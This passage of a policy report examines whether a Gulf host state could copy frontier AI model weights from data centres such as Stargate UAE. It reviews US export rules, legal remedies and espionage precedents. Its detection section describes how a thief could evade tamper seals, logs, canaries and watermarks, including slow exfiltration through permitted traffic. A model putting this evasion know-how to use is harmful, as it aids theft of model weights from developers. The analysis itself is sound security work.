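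The rule's approval of government agencies should worry a developer most. The rule does not name individual agencies, so the approval appears to include State Security. If that service copied the trillion-parameter model, it could lawfully buy the newest American chips to run it. The approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors.

Seizing the hardware might not break the US chip export rules. These rules treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, which can need a licence just as an export does. But no licence is necessary if the new user is on the list of approved recipients. The Ministry of Defence would be an approved recipient if it took over OpenAI's racks.

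### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The Federal Register gives that date in both its explanation and the list, and CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations, still showed it in late August 2026. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April. The dates probably differ because a 270-day period ends on 6 April if counted from the day the rule took effect and on 10 April if counted from the day of publication. The Federal Register's date is the safer one to plan around.

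According to BIS's explanation, the two companies must apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. The rule does not define a US company. The note in the list is stricter and ends the approval on that date unless BIS gives notice, whether or not G42 has become a US company.

Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). To become a US company, G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. It could also put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors would own most of the company, and Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about a sale.

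If G42 became an American company, it would answer to American courts and regulators, and Sheikh Tahnoun's control over the landlord would probably shrink. That would make it harder for the Emirati government to use G42 quietly. Emirati law would still apply inside the building, so police could still search the premises and detain the staff.

### How much oversight the rule gave up

The most pessimistic view of the July rule comes from a Just Security article, which argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the security conditions of earlier shipments. Washington would have less information about Gulf sites and less legal power over them, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft.

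Lawyers who advise exporters describe a more limited change. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule "does not generally ease exports" of advanced chips to the UAE, since unlisted companies still need a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) objects to press reports that described the goods as licence-free, because BIS must approve recipients by name. Egan and colleagues add that listed companies must still obey the end-use and end-user rules in part 744 of the regulations.

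The lawyers are right about the typical Emirati buyer, but their point doesn't help much at Stargate UAE, where the list covers G42, OpenAI and Oracle. Part 744 doesn't help much either, because it restricts, among other things, work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, sales to companies on American blacklists, and supplies for the Chinese military. An Emirati official who copied an American model for his own government's use would not obviously break any of those rules.

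Section 750.7(i) of the export regulations also supports Just Security's view. Under it, licence conditions generally stop applying once a company could ship the same goods without a licence. G42 may therefore no longer have to meet the security conditions of November 2025, even for the chips it received under them.

American developers may keep their security just as tight without the licence condition, because they have their own reasons to guard their weights. But an American site manager can no longer tell a landlord or an Emirati official that letting visitors into the server hall would put the next shipment of chips at risk, and now has to rely on the contract. BIS could bring the conditions back for G42 when its approval expires.

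### The rule of November 2026

Just Security also warned that the July rule removed limits on China's remote use of Emirati data centres. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to address that problem, which took effect on the 19th, and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

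A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". One H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips.

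That is about 0.3 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

The limit also applies across "linked data centers" that pool their work, which could include the sites in a multi-country training run. If so, BIS would add up what a Chinese customer rented at the Emirati site and at a Saudi site. The rule has no exception for sites that American companies operate, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already in place can need a new authorisation if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

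Exporters must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about any violation. This lets Washington see some of G42's business again, but only to look for Chinese customers, so an operator could pass every check while the host's intelligence service copied a model.

The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the legal power to impose these requirements. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A company facing a penalty could challenge the rule in court by arguing that BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

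The table compares the six instruments.

| Instrument | Who has duties | Who checks | What a breach costs | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | – | Penalties through arbitration in London | No |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | The two governments | No published procedure | Loss of chip approvals | Announcements |
| Chip licences, November 2025 | Exporters, G42 and Humain | BIS | Fines, prison, export bans | No |
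| US–Saudi partnership, November 2025 | The two governments | No published procedure | Loss of chip approvals | Announcements |
| July 2026 rule | Exporters and recipients in the UAE | BIS | As for licences, plus removal from the list | Yes |
| November 2026 rule | Exporters and data centre operators | Exporters and BIS | As for licences | Yes |

### The gap on model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt more directly with model weights than any other American rule, but the Commerce Department chose not to enforce it. It would have required a developer to get a licence before sending the UAE a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer does not publish, if the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

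A model trained in Abu Dhabi is not exported from the United States, so a control on US exports would not cover it. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* addressed this by extending the control to some weights produced abroad with equipment that depended on American technology. American law could therefore have applied if a developer moved a checkpoint from Abu Dhabi to a third country.

The rule also required data centre operators that wanted a general approval to import chips to accept baseline security duties from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). These duties drew on FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Companies with the broadest approval could keep no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside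 a group of close allies, which would have limited the Gulf plans of 2025.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department dropped the rule two days earlier. Morrison Foerster describes the following year and a half as a period of uncertainty about which parts of the rule were still valid. The November 2026 rule settled the matter by deleting the control on weights, the extension to weights produced abroad and the approval scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

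A developer that copies its best model's weights to Abu Dhabi today probably needs no American licence, unless BIS has sent it a letter requiring one. Weights have no category of their own, so they most likely fall into EAR99, the catch-all class for items that no specific control covers. Companies can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, provided they do not know of a forbidden user or use.

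Some duties apply to the developer rather than the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A developer that promised strong protection and then neglected security at its Abu Dhabi site could be fined in California, though the amount would be small for a company of that size.

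The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure", wherever it is located. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, asks them to plan, at a minimum, for threats from insiders and from outsiders who do not work for a state. A developer could meet that minimum without a plan for keeping out the host government.

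### Suing the host

If the UAE copied a model, the developer would struggle to sue it in an American court. American courts cannot hear a lawsuit against a foreign state unless an exception in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act applies. One exception covers commercial activity, but judges do not usually regard espionage as commerce. Elliott Broidy, an American businessman, sued Qatar, alleging that it had hacked his emails and passed them to the press, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that Qatar was immune.

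The exception for injuries is no more promising. In 2017 another appeals court dismissed a case against Ethiopia over spyware on a computer in Maryland because part of the wrongdoing had happened abroad, and copying a drive in Abu Dhabi would happen entirely abroad.

Arbitration avoids some of these obstacles. The UAE joined the 1958 New York Convention in 2006, and more than 170 countries now enforce arbitration awards under it. An award against G42 could therefore be enforced in any of them where G42 has assets, including the United States, where Core42 runs data centres. But a party usually cannot be forced to arbitrate unless it has agreed to, and there is no public sign that the Emirati government has accepted arbitration with Microsoft or OpenAI.

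Investment treaties often let a foreign company take a government to arbitration even if the two have no contract. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Britain has had one with the UAE since the 1990s, so an American developer could seek its protection by holding its Emirati business through a British subsidiary, if it set this up before any dispute arose.

The developer would then have to prove that officials had copied its model and estimate its loss. Treaties protect investors mainly against seizure and unfair treatment, and the owner of a copied model still has the model. Even if the developer won, it might not be paid. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, and more than ten years later they were still trying to collect.

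### Withholding chips

The US government can impose a penalty faster than any court could by restricting exports of American chips, because the UAE needs a steady supply of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can remove a company from the approved list, refuse it licences or put it on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

BIS has been slow to use the blacklist even against a private company. The US began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys AI chips, in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed only in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that it would divert chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A case against G42 would be much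 harder to bring, because the US would be accusing a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls.

The April deadline gives American officials an easier option, because they could let G42's approval lapse without accusing anyone. The effect at Stargate UAE might be small, however. The eight American companies' approvals have no end date, so OpenAI or Oracle could import chips for the same halls in its own name.

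A US ban on exporting new chips would not disable the chips already installed in the host country. The ban would hinder a government that wanted to train its own frontier models, because that takes a continuing supply of the latest hardware. But if the government only wanted to use a stolen model, it could do so for years on the chips it already had.

### Investments on both sides

Each government has a lot to lose from a quarrel. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and hosts American military bases, which have become more important since the war with Iran began. The two countries also own parts of each other's AI industries. Microsoft owns a stake in G42, and MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). MGX also co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Anthropic's share listing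 documents don't give the size of any Gulf stake because none reaches the 5 per cent disclosure threshold.

These holdings give the UAE a reason not to steal the models. If a theft became public, it could lower the value of MGX's shares, end the supply of chips and drive American tenants out of the campus. The holdings also give Washington and the developers a reason to keep quiet about a theft. By reporting one, OpenAI would be accusing an investor's home country while it needed that country's computing power.

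Emirati investors also have business ties to President Trump's family. Just Security reports that, before the November 2025 chip approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency business. The Trump family had founded it together with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. MGX used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for its $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. Just Security suggests that the family ties may have helped the UAE, but offers no proof that they influenced the decision. Even so, the ties would make it harder for the public to trust the administration's judgement in a dispute with Abu Dhabi.

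The July rule may also loosen American scrutiny of Emirati investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for security risks, and investors must notify it of some deals that involve critical technology. Egan and colleagues expect companies on the approved list to have fewer mandatory filings. Morgan Lewis thinks only the Emirati government would benefit, because the filing exemption depends on the STA exception, which G42 and Core42 can't use.

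June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's approval without restructuring the company. She told EnterpriseAM that the uncertainty about G42's status would last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". If someone secretly copied a model, the US would have no such evidence unless somebody detected the copying.

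## What host intelligence services have done, and whether a theft would be noticed

According to US court records, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have both obtained private data from American technology companies without permission, the UAE from 2016 to 2019 and Saudi Arabia from 2014 to 2015. Neither case involved a data centre in the Gulf, and neither government is known to have copied data from an American company's servers on its own soil. They have had opportunities to do so. Microsoft, for example, has run data centres in the UAE since 2019. But any copying that went unnoticed would not appear in the public record.

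### Project Raven

From about 2009, an American contractor trained an Emirati government agency in hacking and supported its operations, under licences from the US State Department. Many of the people on one of the contracts, code-named Raven, had worked for American intelligence agencies. In a 2014 licence agreement, the UAE government and the other parties promised not to target Americans or American companies.

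At the end of 2015 the government began moving the work to an Emirati competitor, which a US State Department filing (2023) names as DarkMatter. The new company had little hacking expertise, so it hired Raven's managers for better pay. They carried on in the same building, at the same terminals, but without a US licence. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, later admitted these facts in an agreement with the US Department of Justice (2021). Their old employer had warned them in writing that they would need their own licence.

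In May 2016 DarkMatter paid an American firm about $750,000 for an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to break into a device, which worked on smartphones without the owner touching anything. The team added software to collect data from the phones, and also stole passwords and login tokens issued by American email, cloud storage and social media companies. The team collected data from thousands of targets around the world. Reuters exposed the project in 2019 and reported that the targets included dissidents and journalists, as The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* recounts. The work continued until at least November 2019.

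The three men agreed to pay a total of $1,685,000 under the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The agreement imposed nothing on the Emirati government.

All of this hacking was remote, so it is little evidence of how the UAE would use physical access. The way the UAE escaped the American conditions is a more useful precedent. Those conditions were attached to one contractor's licence, and the UAE changed the employer but kept the people, building and equipment. An Emirati company could likewise hire the engineers who run a training site. They would bring their knowledge of its security, but not the keys if the developer kept those in the United States.

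### Saudi agents inside Twitter

A Saudi official began cultivating Twitter employees in 2014, after a tour of the company's San Francisco office, according to the FBI's *Criminal Complaint*. BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter* reports that he worked for Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince.

One recruit, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. He took a luxury watch and at least $200,000, and looked up the contact details of critics of the royal family. The other, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. The FBI alleges that he began accessing users' accounts in bulk within a week of a trip to Washington in May 2015, when the official was also there. By November he had viewed the private data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them in one day. His job gave him no reason to look at user accounts, but he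 may have kept an old permission on an internal tool. He kept viewing accounts while on leave in Saudi Arabia.

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, took his laptop and sent him home. FBI agents watched him that evening, but he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. A former executive told BuzzFeed News that Twitter's top lawyer had ordered silence about the case. Twitter told at least one Saudi dissident only that a "bug" had exposed his details. The New York Times revealed the case in October 2018 and reported that Western intelligence officials had alerted Twitter. US prosecutors made their charges public in November 2019.

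A jury convicted Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice, in the wrong district, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026).

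Alzabarah's job resembled that of the engineers who would keep a training cluster running in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia recruited him in California, where the FBI could obtain his phone records and search his Apple account. It would not face those risks when recruiting an engineer in Riyadh. A former colleague of Abouammo told BuzzFeed News that American, British and Israeli agencies had also pressed Twitter's media staff for private information.

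### Belgacom and Crypto AG

Allies also spy on each other's companies. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, hacked Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, which is mostly state-owned. It sent three Belgacom engineers to a fake LinkedIn page that infected their computers, then used their access to reach the company's most sensitive systems. The Intercept (2015) dates the attack to 2010 and 2011, but its article *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) dates it to 2011 alone.

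The malware posed as Microsoft software and sent data out during business hours, when the transfers blended into normal traffic. An email server began to malfunction in summer 2012, but staff thought the fault was routine. They recognised the hack only in June 2013, after a Windows update had made the fault worse. People familiar with the investigation thought the malware would otherwise have stayed hidden for several more years.

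Investigators could not fully decrypt the files the malware had collected, so they never learned exactly what Britain had taken. That September, documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden identified GCHQ as the attacker. Belgian prosecutors were reluctant to confront an ally, and sources close to the case expected no charges, compensation or apology.

The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines for their diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. The machines it sold had modifications that let both agencies break the codes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. Iran jailed one of the firm's salesmen for nine months in 1992 on suspicion of spying, but the ownership stayed secret until the Washington Post and its partners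 exposed it in February 2020. The owners had already liquidated the firm in 2018, according to Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020).

The Swiss intelligence service had known about Crypto AG's foreign owners since 1993 and used the knowledge to decrypt messages itself. It did not tell the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, according to SecurityWeek.

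| Case | Access | Time until exposure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkMatter's hacking for the UAE | Remote | About 3 years | Press investigation |
| Saudi agents at Twitter | Two insiders | 1 year to the company, almost 4 to the public | Reportedly, a tip from Western intelligence, then a press report |
| GCHQ at Belgacom | Remote, through three engineers' computers | 2 to 3 years | A faulty email server, then leaked documents |
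| CIA and BND at Crypto AG | Machines altered before delivery | 50 years | Press investigation |

These detection times are probably shorter than is typical, because the table can't include operations that nobody has discovered. Even if a developer noticed a copied model within two years, the host would already have had most of the benefit, since a newer model usually overtakes a frontier model within a year.

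### G42 and China

American officials' warnings about the Gulf have mostly concerned China rather than the host states. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, which Washington has blacklisted. That year the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess Sheikh Tahnoun, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*. Officials were also uneasy about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, because of his past association with DarkMatter, though he was not among the men charged over its hacking.

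G42 responded by removing Huawei equipment, reducing its reliance on Chinese technology and tightening its compliance rules. In February 2024 it told the Financial Times that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Gannon's mission became a back channel between the two governments, and he later took a role helping Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

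In 2025 Commerce Department staff advised against loosening export controls on the UAE, according to a Mail.ru summary of a Politico report. They warned that G42 had relied on Huawei equipment and services and on insecure systems that outsiders could reach, and that executives at some of G42's Emirati partners had worked for Chinese technology firms or invested in them. Senior officials loosened the controls anyway in the July 2026 rule.

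The Emirati side rejects the suspicion. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal AlKaissi, called some of the commentary on the July rule inaccurate and said the company's controls would stay. The Emirati ambassador denied that his country was hedging between Washington and Beijing. G42 told EnterpriseAM in November that it already had "substantial ties to the United States" through its partners and shareholders.

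These claims have some independent support. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, visited a data centre in the UAE and told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that its security controls were robust in many ways. She said many such sites barred Chinese nationals from entering. That rule would not stop an Emirati official, and Adamson cited the Gulf states' own history of surveillance as a separate concern.

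### A host that steals and a host that leaks

A host state that can buy access to a model would need some other reason to steal it. The UAE can already buy access to the most advanced US models, and it aims to build AI infrastructure rather than compete directly with the United States on such models, according to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026). However, a stolen copy would run without the developer's refusals, its records of what users ask, or its power to cut them off, which are the features a security service would most want to avoid. DarkMatter's purchase of a phone exploit is evidence of demand for such a copy, because a model that can find software flaws could do part of the work of developing one.

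A third state could also steal the model without the host's knowledge, by bribing a contractor or getting into the telecoms equipment that serves the campus. Konstantin Pilz, then a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told Transformer in late 2024 that China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained abroad. The host would be a victim too, and would probably help catch the thief unless it wanted to hide its own security failure.

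Deliberate sharing is harder to judge from outside. A host's intelligence service might trade a copy of the model, or an hour alone in the server hall, for something it wanted from Beijing, and the country's leaders might not know. In 2010, Swiss ministers could have promised in good faith that their country was not helping the CIA read other governments' messages, when in fact it was.

American rules deal mainly with leaks to China, so against a host that steals for itself Washington relies mostly on the host's own interests.

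### Why a host might hold back

A proven theft could endanger both the UAE's supply of American chips and its American military protection, at a time when the UAE has reason to want more of each. Abu Dhabi's economic plans depend on a steady supply of those chips, and the licence-free supply to G42 ends in April 2027 unless Washington extends it. The UAE also relies on American forces for protection against further Iranian attacks.

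A theft that weakened OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI would also reduce the value of the UAE's own investment in that company, made through MGX. G42 is also valuable to the government as proof that a company from outside the United States and China can matter in advanced AI, as EnterpriseAM notes. It hopes to host other governments' data, and those governments would have little reason to trust a host that had copied an American company's model weights.

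Suppose that a host expects to gain G from a stolen model, and to lose L if the theft comes out, which happens with probability p. Theft pays only if

G > p × L.

If a theft would gain the host $2 billion and exposure would cost it $50 billion, theft would lose money on average once the chance of exposure passed 4 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but the host has so much to lose that even poor detection might deter it.

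Past cases weaken this argument. Saudi Arabia depended on American protection in 2015 and recruited the Twitter employees anyway. The UAE has since joined the countries with the most favourable export treatment, despite DarkMatter's hacking. Britain apparently suffered no penalty over Belgacom. If governments expect an ally to tolerate the scandal, L is much smaller than the total value of the relationship. The calculation also assumes that whoever orders the theft would bear the loss. A mid-ranking officer who wants a promotion may care more about G than about MGX's shares.

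A host's restraint can also end. Adamson warned that "today's allies are potentially tomorrow's competitors". A host might leave models alone for years while it needs the next shipment of chips, then copy one after losing that shipment in a quarrel with Washington.

### What could reveal a copy

Because copying leaves the original in place, a developer would have to notice the act of copying or find the copy itself.

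A broken tamper seal would show that someone had opened a server case, but not that they had stolen anything, because technicians open cases every day for repairs. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 13,500 repairs a year, and a technician working for the host could get into a server by falsely reporting one fault. After years of testing, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found quick ways to defeat well over a hundred types of commercial seal with simple tools. Seals would not reveal an intelligence service copying data from a cable, since it would not need to open a case.

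Inspectors can count chips and look for added parts, but they can't tell whether someone read a drive a month earlier. The host issues their visas, so it would know when they were coming. Its agents could remove any device they had added before the visit, much as the KGB switched off its typewriter bugs while inspectors were in the Moscow embassy.

Logs are better, particularly if the site sends them to the United States as it writes them, so that nobody in Abu Dhabi can edit them. Twitter's logs recorded Alzabarah's searches in enough detail for the FBI to match them with his phone calls. Yet he continued for six months, since a log helps only if someone reads it and recognises what is abnormal. Abnormal copying is difficult to spot in a training cluster. A run that saves a 12 TB checkpoint every hour writes 288 TB a day, so one extra 2 TB copy of the weights would add less than 1 per cent.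 Someone who tapped a cable between racks would create no log entry.

A patient thief could avoid a sudden jump in outgoing traffic as well. Sending the trillion-parameter model over a year, compressed to 0.5 TB, takes

4,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 31,500,000 seconds = about 127 kilobits per second,

which is less than 1 per cent of the 18 Mb/s that the reinforcement-learning site described earlier would send home. The thief would have to hide the data inside that permitted traffic. Patience has a cost, however, because the model would be a year old when the last piece arrived. It also works badly during training, when the weights keep changing and pieces copied weeks apart no longer fit together. A slow leak is therefore a bigger threat to a finished model on an inference site.

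Developers can plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when someone uses them. A fake checkpoint might trigger an alert when a program opens it, and a fake password when someone tries it. Canaries work well against an intruder exploring a live network, but they do little against an intelligence service that copies a whole drive and examines it on an offline computer, because the alarm cannot reach the developer.

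Intelligence reporting has the best record against state thieves. Western officials reportedly warned Twitter, and leaked documents identified GCHQ. But Pilz told Transformer that the US would have more limited intelligence capabilities for investigating and preventing theft abroad. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, said in the same article that companies should expect model weights to be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad. The FBI could follow a suspect's car and search his accounts with a court order in California, but in Abu Dhabi it would need the permission of the government it suspected. The CIA and NSA could still secretly collect intelligence there, but they might not tell a company what they found if doing so would expose a source.

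If nothing else reveals a theft, it may still be noticed when the copy turns up. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a private model from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old, watermarked version. Developers can make copies easier to recognize by training a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. They can also make small, harmless changes to the finished weights at each inference site, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the site it came from.

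This method caught Miqu because the leaker published the model. An intelligence service could keep a stolen model on an isolated network and use it for translation, hacking or surveillance, where the developer could not ask it the secret question. If a host did want to release a model based on the stolen one, it could retrain it beforehand to weaken the watermark. It could also claim that its engineers had trained their own model on the American one's public answers, which would produce a similar style. Even comparing weights may not settle whether a model was copied. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a statistical comparison that it said showed Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei denied it.

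Several weak checks can add up. Five independent checks, each with a 20 per cent chance of catching a thief, would together catch

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent.

A host with physical access could avoid the seals, logs, canaries and watermark by tapping a cable inside the building, storing the data offline and never releasing the model. The developer would then depend on an intelligence source or a defector to learn of the theft.

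Even a developer that found signs of theft might not learn much more. After investigators found malware on Belgacom's main routers, the company let only Cisco, the manufacturer, handle them and told its outside security experts to stop work. It then announced that there was "no indication of any impact" on customers or their data. In Abu Dhabi, the police investigating a theft would report to the government suspected of it, and Khazna would control access to the building.

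## The dispute over training frontier models abroad

American officials, companies and researchers have argued about Gulf data centres since at least 2024, mostly over whether their chips would reach China. Fewer have said whether a developer should train its best model there, although the 2025 deals did not rule it out. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the new sites to serve American and Gulf companies "training and operating cutting-edge models".

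### The supporters' case

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was one of the most prominent defenders of the Gulf deals. In Riyadh, he said there was "not a risk" of American technology reaching the wrong hands through "a friend like Saudi Arabia", according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. In July 2025, he said that the Gulf states would "honour our security agreement" and that people had exaggerated stories of chip smuggling, according to The National (2025).

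Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also warned that China was catching up in advanced chips, according to NDTV. They argued that countries with AI ambitions might buy from Huawei if Washington refused to sell. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* that by March 2026 Sacks was calling the sale of chips to the UAE a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard.

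In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, described the security guarantees. Emirati organisations would use American technology in a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments, according to Combs, in *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*. Al Otaiba said American companies' direct involvement would further protect the technology from "diversion or unauthorised access". In his full statement, published in UAE Preferred's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), he called the arrangement a global benchmark and cited the UAE's record with American weapons and its civilian nuclear programme.

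The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. International inspectors can count the fuel at a reactor and notice if any is missing. Auditors can count chips in the same way, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal it. Oversight by both governments would also make the host state one of the inspectors. The July 2026 export rule did not require the audits that Al Otaiba had promised.

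The planned division of the chips gives the supporters a better argument. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20 per cent going to G42 and the rest to American companies, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. American companies would therefore run most of the chips, though still in Emirati buildings.

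In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export industry for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Reuters reported that Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

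Both of these plans involve running finished models, and the argument about Huawei doesn't require training in the Gulf either. The United States could sell chips to the UAE for chatbots and hospital software while OpenAI trained its next model in Texas.

Huawei might also struggle to replace the Americans. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that China will make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. That would make it hard for Huawei to equip a gigawatt campus abroad. Huawei can still compete for ordinary cloud customers, since it already has a cloud region in Riyadh.

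### The case against an authoritarian host

Researchers at RAND and the Special Competitive Studies Project warned in 2024 that models trained abroad would be easier to steal. One of them, Konstantin Pilz, also told Transformer that a host could train models itself and send them to China. He added that the host gains influence over safety rules and over who may use the chips.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that thieves are more likely to fail if developers train in the United States. It says American intelligence agencies have more resources and expertise than their foreign counterparts and can respond to cyberattacks on domestic sites. The argument is even stronger when the suspected thief is the host state.

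A July 2026 Just Security article said the administration had "handed away" control over computing power, potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets. An earlier Just Security article quoted an unnamed American official who thought "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" could be in the UAE.

A Gulf company might also train a frontier model of its own. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calculated that about 400,000 H100-equivalent chips over two years would put Emirati or Saudi companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. A single company with more than a million by 2027 could have enough for the world's largest training cluster. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first phase of Stargate UAE would have fewer than 400,000 H100 equivalents and the full one-gigawatt project well over a million. G42 probably owns those chips, although OpenAI will use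 them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to treat taking money from authoritarian governments as separate from giving them power. In 2025 he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He called this "a real downside" but said a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

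In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". The passage, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, was mainly about China. He also warned in the essay that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres on their territory, though this worried him less than China did.

Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* rejects spreading American technology as a form of trade policy. He compares AI to nuclear weapons and wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Countries "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the group's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The UAE would have trouble meeting that standard after DarkMatter's hacking of dissidents and journalists.

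Anthropic's own choices are less strict than Amodei's argument. The company has taken money from MGX, and Microsoft offers Anthropic's models on chips in the UAE. These choices partly fit his argument, because a small shareholder has no physical access to servers. But copies of Anthropic's trained models are probably already in the UAE.

Sceptics who object to training in "authoritarian" countries do not always separate two objections. One applies to any host state, since it can reach the machines, and Britain's hacking of Belgacom shows that democracies also spy on their allies' companies. The other is specific to authoritarian hosts, where no independent judge could refuse the government access and the government is more likely to use a stolen model against its own citizens.

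### Deciding by workload

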